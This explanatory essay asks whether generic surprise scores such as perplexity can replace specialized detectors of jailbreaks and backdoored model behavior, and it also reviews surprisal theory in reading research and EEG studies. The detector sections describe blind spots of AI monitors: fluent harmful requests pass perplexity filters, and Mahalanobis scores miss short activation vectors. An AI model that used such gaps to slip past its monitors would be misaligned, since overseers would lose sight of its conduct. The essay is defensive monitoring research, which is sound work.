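# Can generic surprise signals replace specialized detectors of anomalous model behavior?

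## Surprise, likelihood and anomaly detectors

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out observations that differ markedly from normal ones, such as a fraudulent card payment or a torn thread in a carpet. Labeled examples of anomalies are usually scarce and rarely cover everything that could go wrong. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that most methods therefore fit a model to normal data and treat large deviations from it as anomalies.

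Companies that run AI models want to know when a user has sent a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse), or when a model has started to behave in a way that nobody intended. One signal that takes little extra work to obtain is surprise, meaning how improbable a text is under a model of ordinary text, because language models already compute it in normal operation. Specialized detectors take more work to build because they need access to a model's internals or examples of known misbehavior, and often both.

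### Surprisal and perplexity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that does come next is the negative logarithm of its probability. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits.

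The probabilities of successive words multiply, so the words' surprisals add. For example, if the words of a four-word sentence have probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, each given the words before it, the sentence has probability 1/256 and a total surprisal of 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 8 bits.

A text's total probability falls as it gets longer, so to compare texts of different lengths, we average the surprisal per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. The sentence above averages 2 bits per word, so its perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if there were four equally likely words at every step. (Natural logarithms give the same perplexity, with surprisal measured in nats and e as the base.) Averaging can hide a single unlikely token. A token with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, but it raises the average of a hundred-token text by at most 0.1 bits.

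### Density, and why coordinates matter

Images are usually modeled as continuous data, and so are activations, the vectors of numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so statisticians instead use density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume around a point. The negative logarithm of the density then serves as surprisal.

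However, density depends on the coordinates used to record the data, even when they hold the same information. For example, if a quantity x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, values near 0 look rare. If we record x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere, so no value looks rarer than any other. If we record x⁴, the density is highest near 0.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a general version of this. By choosing a suitable invertible change of coordinates, one can give each point whatever density one likes, and so mislead a detector that flags low density even when its density model is perfect. One could reply that nobody stores pictures in such perverse coordinates. But pixels are a convention too, and the idea that low density *in pixels* means "abnormal" is an extra assumption, which Le Lan and Dinh want people to state openly. Discrete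 tokens escape this particular problem, since relabeling them leaves their probabilities unchanged. (High-dimensional data bring another difficulty, the typical set: nearly all samples can lie away from the point of highest density.)

### From a score to a detector

Any score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. A common method is to compute the score on a batch of normal examples, take the 99th percentile, and flag anything that scores higher. The false-positive rate, the share of normal examples flagged, will then be about 1%. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of anomalies flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

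Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If one example in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore uses the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example. If three normal examples score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the anomalies tend to look more normal than the normal data. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so average surprisal and perplexity, which rank them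 identically, always have the same AUROC.

The AUROC also averages over thresholds that no one would use. A detector that ranks every anomaly above 90% of normal examples but below the remaining 10% has an AUROC of 0.9, yet it catches nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another detector might rank half the anomalies above every normal example and scatter the other half at random. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but most operators would prefer it because it catches half the anomalies with almost no false alarms.

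### Two questions inside "generic versus specialized"

The contrast between generic and specialized detectors conflates two separate choices: what the detector scores and what data it is fitted on. A detector can score either text (the input or output) or activations. A one-class detector needs only normal examples, while a targeted detector needs labeled examples of the fault. Together, these choices give four kinds of detector.

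| | Fitted on normal data only | Trained on labeled examples of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores the text** | Perplexity filter | Text classifier |
| **Scores the activations** | Mahalanobis detector | Probe |

A perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A text classifier is a model trained on harmful and harmless texts. A Mahalanobis detector measures how far a new activation vector lies from the activations on a trusted set of examples, on which the model behaves normally. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on labeled activations. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training probes for Google's models on data that includes harmless prompts that tend to cause false alarms.

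Some methods don't fit neatly into the table. The same paper pairs its probe with a second stage that takes more compute, a prompted language model. Such a model may need no labeled examples, but someone still had to know which fault to describe in the prompt. Ruff and colleagues also discuss *outlier exposure*, in which developers train a detector on large amounts of miscellaneous data as stand-ins for the anomalies they lack.

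The second choice can matter a lot even when the first stays fixed, as Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They took a model that summarizes BBC articles and used its averaged activations on the input to try to recognize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A Mahalanobis detector fitted on BBC articles reached an AUROC of 0.651. A linear classifier on the same vectors, trained to tell BBC articles from general web text, reached 0.997. The classifier had no CNN or Daily Mail labels, so it falls between the two columns, but training it with web text as a contrast was enough to make detection nearly perfect.

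A likely reason is that most directions in activation space are unrelated to the anomaly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this on four image classifiers. They restricted a Mahalanobis detector to the directions that worked best for detecting a given set of unfamiliar images. This gave the detector an unfair advantage, because choosing those directions requires having the images beforehand. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But when they tested one of the classifiers further, the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on the others. Labels therefore help identify useful directions, but those directions may not help detect the next anomaly.

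Activations also don't always contain the needed information. In the same paper, a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks had nearly the same activations for dogs as for cats, because that task didn't require features that distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis AUROC for dogs was 0.537, barely above chance.

### Mahalanobis distance is surprise in another space

A Mahalanobis detector sounds like a piece of geometry, but a few lines of algebra turn it into a likelihood. Suppose that the activations on normal data are vectors z of d numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance of z from the mean is

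D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the Gaussian density is

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) · (det Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−D²/2).

Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(z) = D²/2 + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every z, so ranking examples by D² or by improbability gives the same order, the same flags and the same AUROC. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary less. If normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along an independent second axis, a step of 10 from the mean adds half a nat to the score along the first axis (D² = 1) and 50 nats along the second (D² = 100).

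Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this detector to deep image classifiers. They fitted one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They noted that this score amounts to a measure of log density. In one of their tests, with a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of normal images, the detector caught 90.9% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a Gaussian at each layer of three language models, and a thousand ordinary sentences were enough for the fit. They call the resulting score "surprisal", although it measures how improbable a vector is, rather than a word.

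So some feature-level detectors, which read activations or quantities derived from them, compute the same kind of quantity as a perplexity filter. They differ in the space they work in and in how well they model normality. A language model's token probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of text, whereas a Gaussian is a crude guess at how activations are distributed, and often a bad one. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that in many image networks, the length of the activation vector varies far more than a Gaussian would allow, and that the Mahalanobis score largely follows this length. Images with short vectors therefore pass as normal whatever they show, and even images of a single flat color often go undetected.

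With thresholds that rejected 5% of normal images, the detector missed 58.2% of unfamiliar images on one network and 31.3% on another that was slightly less accurate as a classifier. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian consistently improved detection across 44 networks. The rescaling changed only the representation, not the images or the networks, so the improvement is roughly what one would expect from Le Lan and Dinh.

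### Unusual inputs, harmful inputs, unusual computation

A detector can work as designed and still miss what an operator cares about, because "anomalous" has several meanings. A question in a rare dialect is unusual but harmless, while a fluent, polite request for help with a poisoning is harmful and may use entirely ordinary wording. Low probability alone cannot separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, or even a rare normal input from one that comes from a different distribution. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a detector for pictures of cats. A LaPerm, which is an uncommon breed of cat, and a dog both have low probability under the distribution of cats, but only the dog comes from a different distribution.

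A model's internal computation can be unusual even when its input and output are not. A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which may be a common word. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, notes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that a model may act abnormally on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. A perplexity filter can't detect those reasons, but a Mahalanobis detector might if the unusual computation moves the activations far enough in a direction where they normally vary little.

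### What a substitute would have to do

To replace an operator's existing targeted detector, a surprise score would have to catch a comparable share of the anomalies that matter, at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate. It would have to do this for unforeseen faults as well as known ones.

The tolerable false-positive rate can be very low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the jailbreak defenses that Anthropic developed for its Claude models, reports a system that refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate was about 0.05% or lower. A perplexity filter with its threshold at the 99th percentile of normal prompts would refuse 1% of them, twenty times that rate, and when attacks are rare, most of its refusals would be mistakes. The same system could tolerate more flags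 at its first stage, a linear probe that flagged about 5.5% of traffic, because a flag there only sent the exchange to a second classifier. A surprise score too imprecise to justify refusals might still work for that first stage.

The case for a generic surprise score is stronger for unforeseen faults. Ruff and colleagues point out that labeled anomalies seldom represent everything abnormal, and a test set full of the faults a targeted detector was trained on will make that detector look better than it is. A fairer test leaves one kind of fault out of the training data, then compares both detectors on that kind and on the familiar ones at the same false-positive rate. If the surprise score does better only on the left-out kind, it is worth running beside the targeted detector but cannot replace it.

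## Reading times and garden-path sentences

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have argued for 25 years about how much a single surprise signal can explain why people read some words quickly, pause on others and sometimes go back to reread. According to surprisal theory, how hard a word is to read depends on its surprisal, whatever made the word improbable. The rival view is that readers misunderstand the structure of some sentences and must rebuild it, which adds difficulty that needs its own measure.

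### Surprisal theory

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, considered a reader who keeps track of every grammatical structure that fits the words so far, each with a probability. Every new word rules some of these structures out. Hale proposed that the mental load at a word depends on how much probability the word eliminates:

surprisal = −log (P_after / P_before)

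Here P_before is the total probability of the structures that fit the sentence up to the previous word, and P_after is the total for those that still fit after the new word. If a word eliminates three quarters of the probability, one quarter remains and the surprisal is 2 bits.

Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, started from a different idea, that the effort goes into shifting mental resources between interpretations, and arrived at the same quantity. The size of such a shift in beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new beliefs and the old:

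D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(T) · log (new(T) / old(T))

with the sum running over all structures T. It is easy to see why this equals surprisal. A complete structure includes the words of the sentence, so a new word either rules it out or leaves it standing. The survivors keep their relative odds, but their probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so each grows by the same factor, 1/p, where p is the probability the reader gave to the new word. The log ratio is therefore −log p for every survivor, and so is the average.

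This result makes the theory easy to test. Researchers don't need to know which structures readers are considering, because the probability of the next word reflects all of them. A language model can supply that probability, and the theory predicts that reading time rises by a fixed number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal.

### Natural text, and the trouble with better models

In the usual test, which Wilcox (2025) describes in *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*, people read ordinary prose while researchers record how long they spend on each word. The researchers then check whether surprisal helps predict those times after accounting for factors like word length and frequency.

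The theory also predicts that reading time falls linearly with the logarithm of a word's probability. In an example from the review *Prediction in reading*, raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should save as much time as raising it from 0.5 to 1, because each change removes one bit of surprisal. If readers instead prepared for words in proportion to their probability, the first change would save only a tenth as much time as the second. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, fitted flexible curves to several collections of reading data and found support for the logarithmic relationship. Smith and Levy had reported a logarithmic effect in 2013, and Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory in eleven languages in 2023. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than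 humans?*, cite both among the evidence that surprisal and reading times correlate robustly on natural text.

Among older and weaker language models, those that predicted text better also gave better estimates of reading time, but Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for more recent ones. They used surprisal from 17 models in three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, to predict two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people who read ten stories, and the other from ten people whose eye movements researchers tracked over 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both data sets, the smallest model gave the best fit, and the fit got worse as models in the family got better at predicting text.

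Larger models may fit reading times worse because they assign too little surprisal to nouns, adjectives and especially names, which people read more slowly than the models predict. Oh and Schuler attribute the low surprisal to the models' having memorized sequences from far more text than any person reads. Training data seem to matter more than model size here. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) compared models at different stages of training and found that most fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, then drifted away from human expectations.

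Surprisal theory is about the probabilities in a reader's head, so none of this refutes it. A language model only approximates those probabilities, and a model that can complete an obscure politician's name approximates them poorly. A mismatch between surprisal and reading time could therefore come from an error in the theory or in the model's probability estimates.

### Garden-path sentences

The largest known mismatch involves sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". Most people first take the girl to be feeding the lamb, which leaves no place for "remained". But the sentence is grammatical, and it means that someone fed the lamb to the girl and she remained calm. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening misleads the reader. Adding "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the extra time people take on "remained" and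 the words just after it when "who was" is missing.

Surprisal theory can account for this naturally. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb" a reader assigns a probability of 63/64 to the structure in which the girl does the feeding and 1/64 to the one in which someone feeds the lamb to her. Suppose also that "remained" is impossible under the first structure and has a probability of 1/32 under the second. Its overall probability is then 1/64 × 1/32 = 1/2048, a surprisal of 11 bits. In the unambiguous version only the second structure is available, so the surprisal is 5 bits. The ambiguity adds 6 bits, and the theory predicts that the reader will slow down by the time it takes to process them.

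The theory thus predicts the size of the slowdown as well as its existence, and Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, set out to measure it precisely. They had 2,000 people read sentences on a screen one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal each word and hide the one before. Each person read 92 sentences. Forty were "fillers", ordinary sentences from published texts, and only four came from any one experimental condition, so that people would not get used to the trick. The experiment included three kinds of garden path, with 24 matched sets of sentences:

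| Garden-path sentence | What removes the ambiguity | Slowdown on the word after "remained" |
|---|---|---|
| The girl **fed** the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| When the girl **attacked** the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
| The girl **found** the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

In the filler sentences, each extra bit of surprisal from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was associated with about 1.1 ms more reading time on the word itself and another 1.1 ms on the next word, plus smaller delays on later words. If surprisal is all that matters, the same rate should hold in garden-path sentences.

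Surprisal predicts a much smaller slowdown than readers show. Timkey and colleagues give a simplified calculation for the "fed" sentences. Over "remained" and the next two words, the ambiguity adds about 4 bits of GPT-2 surprisal. At roughly 2 ms per bit, readers should slow down by 8 ms, but they slowed down by more than 300 ms, nearly 40 times as much. Rounding the rate up to 3 ms per bit would raise the prediction to only 12 ms. To reach 300 ms at 2 ms per bit, the ambiguity would have to add 150 bits, which in the example above means giving the correct structure a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

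The models also failed to predict the order of difficulty. The "fed" sentences were hardest for people and the "found" sentences easiest, by a wide margin, but Huang and colleagues could not distinguish the models' three predicted slowdowns from one another. A different exchange rate between surprise and reading time would not fix this, because it would scale all three predictions together and leave their order unchanged. An older type of neural network, trained on Wikipedia, failed in much the same way as GPT-2.

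Many readers never corrected their misreading. When asked afterwards a question such as whether the girl had fed the lamb, people answered correctly only 44% of the time for the "fed" sentences and 37% for the "attacked" ones, compared with 91% for fillers. Outright errors, such as "the doctors stops working", slowed readers by only 57 ms, much less than the two harder types of garden-path sentence, which contain no error. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss a wrong verb ending as a typo, while a garden-path sentence forces them to work out a new structure.

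They conclude that either people's expectations differ greatly from language models' predictions, or predictability explains less of reading difficulty than many psycholinguists have assumed, or both. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, had earlier tried to defend the theory by supposing that readers give more weight to grammar than language models do. They trained networks to predict each word's grammatical role as well as the word itself, so that surprise about the role could be converted into reading time at its own rate. The predicted slowdowns grew but were still about ten times too small.

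### Limiting the number of structures

People have limited memories, and a reader who can hold only a few structures at once may drop the correct one before reaching "remained". In the worked example, a reader who had dropped the 1/64 possibility would give "remained" zero probability, and therefore infinite surprisal. A language model with no such limit might keep both structures and so assign the word a lower surprisal than a person would.

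Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit sentence structures, or parses, as they predict words. This let the researchers set how many parses a model kept after each word, from 1 to 1,000. They trained 20 of these models, half of them on a 100-million-word collection meant to resemble what a child hears and reads. They then used the same filler sentences as before to convert surprisal into milliseconds of reading time.

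Tighter memory limits raised the predicted garden-path effects, which were usually largest when a model kept between two and ten parses. (Models that kept only one parsed so poorly that "remained" was a bad fit even in the unambiguous sentences.) But the predicted effects were still far below the human slowdowns in all three constructions. On the fillers, which were ordinary sentences, surprisal fitted reading times better when the models kept more parses. So no single memory limit can give the best fit to both kinds of sentence.

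The researchers then forced the models into the wrong reading by discarding every one of the 1,000 parses that was compatible with the correct one. They calculated the surprisal of "remained" from the rest, but this still left most of the slowdown unexplained, because the models gave "remained" a fair amount of probability even under a structure where it is ungrammatical.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that readers need some further process, such as going back over the sentence to repair its structure. The experiment is strong evidence that memory limits aren't the whole explanation, but surprisal theory could still be defended. Neural networks rarely rule out any word entirely, and people may give a word that doesn't fit a much lower probability than the networks do.

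### Training a model on reading times

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) set out to make a model whose probabilities matched people's, rather than look for an existing one. They trained GPT-2 further on the garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues' experiment, adjusting its probabilities until reading times calculated from its surprisal came close to the real ones.

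The model could lower the surprisal of ordinary words, which would raise the apparent number of milliseconds per bit and inflate the predicted slowdowns without changing the surprisal of "remained". The researchers saw this in early trials and added a penalty for drift in that rate. They also tested each model only on sentences that it had not trained on and that shared no ambiguous verbs or critical words with the training set.

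Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted about 7% of the human slowdown on the word after "remained" for the "fed" sentences, 15% for the "attacked" sentences and 19% for the "found" sentences. Afterwards it predicted 73%, 73% and 83%, and its predicted slowdowns put the three constructions in the right order. Its surprisal also became a better predictor of reading times on three collections of natural text. However, the training made it a somewhat worse language model. Its perplexity on one of those collections rose from 53 to 80, and its accuracy on a test of grammatical knowledge fell from 82% to 80%.

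Some of what the model learned carried over between constructions. Training on the "fed" sentences alone raised its predicted slowdown from 9.6 ms to 51.5 ms for the "found" sentences and from 18.1 ms to 48.9 ms for the "attacked" sentences. This makes it less likely that the model simply memorized sentence patterns.

A method this flexible might fit anything, so Yoshida and colleagues also tried it on a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. In "the reporter that the senator attacked", people slow down at "attacked", although the preceding words make a verb quite predictable. The usual explanation is that they have to recall "the reporter" to work out who was attacked. Training mostly failed to reproduce this slowdown. The best model captured only 22% of it, and most of the models became worse at predicting reading times on natural text. This is some evidence that the success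 with garden paths reflects something about predictability, though the experiment used just 24 pairs of sentences, and a larger training set might have changed the result.

The success creates a problem for surprisal theory. According to the theory, reading times follow from some set of probabilities in the reader's head. If researchers may adjust a model's probabilities until they predict the reading times correctly, they can explain almost any slow word by calling it improbable. To avoid this, psycholinguists can estimate the probabilities independently by asking people to continue a sentence and counting how many choose each word. But a few hundred answers cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million, and garden paths depend on words about that rare.

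Yoshida and colleagues accept this and suggest two ways to make the theory falsifiable. Researchers could restrict how a model gets its probabilities, for example by allowing only natural text in amounts that a person might encounter. Or they could require that the competing sentence structures exist side by side in the brain, so that brain recordings could provide evidence against the theory. The first restriction would exclude their own model, which learned from reading times. It would also weaken surprisal theory, since the grammar networks trained on about as much text as a child encounters failed to predict most of the slowdown.

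### Forward reading and rereading

When people read by pressing a key to reveal each word, the time between presses combines everything they do. Eye tracking can separate the time they spend on a word before moving on from the time they spend going back. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty in language comprehension* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the eye movements of 368 people reading the same kinds of sentences with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models of many designs and sizes.

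Surprisal predicted reading times well when readers' eyes moved forward from the critical word. Averaged over the three garden-path constructions, the ambiguity added 17 ms to the time on that word, and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 12 ms, within the margin of error. The fit was worse on the next word in sentences like the "fed" ones, where people took 33 ms longer and the prediction was 11 ms. Surprisal greatly underpredicted rereading. Ambiguity made people 92% more likely to look back from the critical word, while the largest prediction from any of the main models was 8%. When people did look back, they took 313 ms longer to get past the critical word than in the unambiguous version, and 584 ms longer to get past the next word. The predicted delay was at most 29 ms for either word.

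The researchers checked whether a different conversion rate from surprisal to reading time could explain the gap. At the most generous rate they could justify for rereading, 12.4 ms per bit, the ambiguity would need to add about 34 bits to reach even the low end of the plausible range for the 584 ms effect. The highest surprisal that the model in question gave to any word in the experiment was 25 bits. Replacing the linear relationship with a curve would not help either, because any function of GPT-2's surprisal alone must predict the same reading time for words with the same surprisal. Among words with a GPT-2 surprisal between 12 and 15 bits, trials with rereading took an average of 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences.

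These results don't strictly refute Yoshida and colleagues, because their retrained model assigns different surprisals and their reading times all came from key presses. But the results do make that defense of surprisal less attractive. Ordinary models already predict roughly the right delay when the eyes move forward, so a model that gave the critical word enough surprisal to explain the rereading would presumably predict too long a delay in those cases. A defender could answer that expectations vary from one reading to the next, and that people move on when they happen to have had the right structure in mind. Sorting the trials by whether the eyes moved forward or back would then separate easy readings from hard ones, and surprisal would still affect both.

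Timkey and colleagues prefer a two-stage account, in which surprisal explains the routine effort of processing a word and a second process starts when the reader cannot fit the word into the sentence. They see a parallel in an earlier brain-activity experiment, where odd sentence endings always evoked an N400 response, and also a large P600 response when readers looked back. The two-stage account fits the eye movements better than surprisal alone, but it is incomplete because it doesn't yet predict how long the second process should take.

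### A separate measure for structure

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose a way to measure the missing part. (Hale introduced surprisal theory in 2001.) Their measure keeps the idea that difficulty reflects a change in beliefs, but counts only beliefs about the sentence's structure, not its words.

A word's surprisal is the sum of two parts. The first is the KL divergence between the reader's beliefs about sentence structure before and after the word. The second is the average surprisal the word would still have if the reader already held the new beliefs. In the worked example, "remained" has a surprisal of 11 bits, of which 6 come from abandoning the wrong structure and 5 from the choice of that particular verb. An unusual noun in an ordinary position might also have 11 bits, but nearly all of them would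 belong to the second part. Surprisal theory predicts the same reading difficulty for both words, while a measure of structural change alone predicts more difficulty for "remained".

By this definition the structural part can never exceed the surprisal, so it cannot explain longer delays at the same rate per bit. It needs its own rate. Zhou and colleagues also tried a broader family of measures, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable setting α:

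D_α(new ‖ old) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ new(T) · (new(T) / old(T))^(α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to changes in the most likely structures and less to changes in the unlikely ones.

To calculate the beliefs, they trained a parser on sentences with the remaining words masked, much as people in the experiment saw dashes in place of upcoming words. They then compared the size of each belief update with the slowdowns that Huang and colleagues had measured. Ordinary surprisal predicted equal difficulty for the "fed" sentences, the hardest for people, and the "found" sentences, the easiest. A version of Arehalli and colleagues' grammatical surprisal identified the easiest construction but could not separate the other two. Only the belief update ranked all three in the same order as the human slowdowns, even when the conversion to reading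 time was estimated from ordinary sentences alone. Larger values of α brought the predicted slowdowns closer to the human ones, but the predictions were still too small.

Ordering three constructions correctly is a weak test, since a random ranking would do so one time in six. The result also depended on choices that don't follow from the theory. In preliminary tests, a more widely used format for sentence structures often failed to produce the human pattern, as did measures based on cross-entropy instead of divergence. Within a single construction, the belief update was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences people would find hardest. Sentences of the same construction go through nearly the same change of structure, so a measure that ignores the words can barely distinguish them, even though some "attacked" sentences slowed people down by about 60 ms and others by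 more than 250 ms.

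## Different kinds of linguistic anomaly in brains and language models

Surprisal is a single number, so it can indicate that a word is odd but not what is wrong with it. A typo, a wrong verb ending and an absurd claim could all have a surprisal of 12 bits. Reading times have much the same limitation. Electrical recordings from the scalp are more informative, because different kinds of anomaly can produce responses at different times and with opposite signs.

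### The N400 and P600

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Researchers show people sentences one word at a time and average the voltage that follows a chosen word across many trials, which largely cancels out unrelated brain activity.

The N400 is a negative wave that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears. The review *Time is of the Essence* recounts how Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it by accident, using sentences like "I take my coffee with cream and dog". Most words evoke some N400, so researchers measure how much larger it is for an unexpected word than for an expected one. *Category Mistakes Electrified* notes that printing a word in larger type, which is also unexpected, typically doesn't enlarge the N400. The P600 is a positive wave around 600 ms, which researchers first linked to grammatical errors.

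This looked like evidence for two specialized detectors in the brain, one for meaning and one for grammar. But in 2005, Kim and Osterhout reported an experiment with sentences like these:

- "The dusty tabletop was devouring" evokes a larger N400.
- "The hearty meal was devouring" evokes a larger P600.

Both sentences are grammatical up to that point, and both have the same fault, since tabletops and meals don't eat. If the N400 detected errors of meaning, both should have evoked it. The difference is that changing "devouring" to "devoured" repairs only the second sentence, because people devour meals but not tabletops.

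Other experiments fit the simple division less well. After "The student is going to the library to borrow a", the word "sofa" evokes only an N400, but "hook", which is one letter away from "book", evokes both waves. "James unlocked the gardener" evokes only an N400 by itself, but both waves when a short story precedes it. "James unlocked the laptop" also evokes an N400, although nothing is wrong with it.

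### Splitting surprisal in two

Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, propose that readers first form a rough idea of a word, partly from what they expected, and then work out what is really on the page. Let c be the context, x the word on the page, and w any word the reader might take it for. Before seeing x, the reader has expectations p₀(w | c). After some processing, the reader's beliefs are

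p_λ(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) · e^(−λ·d(w, x))

The distance d(w, x) between the two words is a weighted sum of their differences in spelling and meaning. The parameter λ controls how much the input counts. At λ = 0 the reader relies on expectations alone, and as λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to x.

The amount of processing is the KL divergence between these beliefs and the original expectations. With complete processing, only x is left and, as in Levy's derivation, the divergence equals the word's surprisal, S = −ln p₀(x | c). Stopping at a moderate λ gives a smaller divergence, and this divides the total in two:

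A = D(p_λ ‖ p₀) (shallow surprisal)

B = S − A (deep surprisal)

Li and Futrell propose that the N400 is proportional to A and the P600 to B, each with its own constant.

For example, suppose that after "The hearty meal was" a reader gives "devoured" a probability of 63/64 and "devouring" 1/64, so "devouring" has a surprisal of 6 bits. The two words are similar, so e^(−λ·d) might only divide the weight of "devoured" by 7, to 9/64, while "devouring" stays at 1/64. The reader is still 90% sure that the word is "devoured", which is a small change in belief, so A is 0.15 bits and B is the remaining 5.85.

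Suppose that after "The dusty tabletop was" the reader gives "dirty" a probability of 63/64 and "devouring" 1/64. The surprisal of "devouring" is again 6 bits. But "dirty" is so unlike "devouring" that its weight might fall by a factor of 6,300, which leaves the reader 99% sure of "devouring". A is then 5.86 bits and B is 0.14. So the predicted response is a P600 for the meal and an N400 for the tabletop, even though the total is the same. Recovering the two parts from the total requires also knowing which other words the reader might have mistaken this one for.

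### How well the split fits

Li and Futrell simulated seven published EEG studies. They used GPT-2 for the expectations and GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, to generate ten corrections of each sentence, which represented the words a reader might have in mind. The table gives averages, in nats, over all sentences of each type.

| Example | Larger response in people | Shallow | Deep | GPT-2 surprisal |
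|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dusty tabletop was **devouring** | N400 | 4.56 | 0.33 | 9.42 |
| The hearty meal was **devouring** | P600 | 1.52 | 1.74 | 8.72 |
| The victims reported robbery to **markets** | N400 | 7.99 | 0.17 | 13.41 |
| The victims reported robbery **police** | P600 | 1.97 | 3.81 | 13.52 |
| … into an amusing **hearse** | N400 | 4.74 | 0.21 | 8.74 |
| … into an amusing **anecdotes** | P600 | 1.05 | 1.79 | 7.53 |
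| … into an amusing **antidote** | Both | 2.63 | 1.39 | 8.49 |

GPT-2's surprisal is nearly the same for the two robbery sentences, yet people respond to them differently and the split predicts how. (The two parts add up to less than GPT-2's surprisal because the simulation compares each word only with the suggested corrections, not with the whole vocabulary.)

For three of the studies, Li and Futrell also compared these quantities with the responses on individual trials. Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two, while ordinary GPT-2 surprisal didn't significantly predict the P600 in any of them. An earlier version of the model, described in *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (Li and Futrell, 2022), gave the same result for the "anecdote" sentences. Similarly, *Distinct social-linguistic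 processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) reports that surprisal from Qwen2-Audio, a newer model that takes speech as input, predicted the N400 but not the P600.

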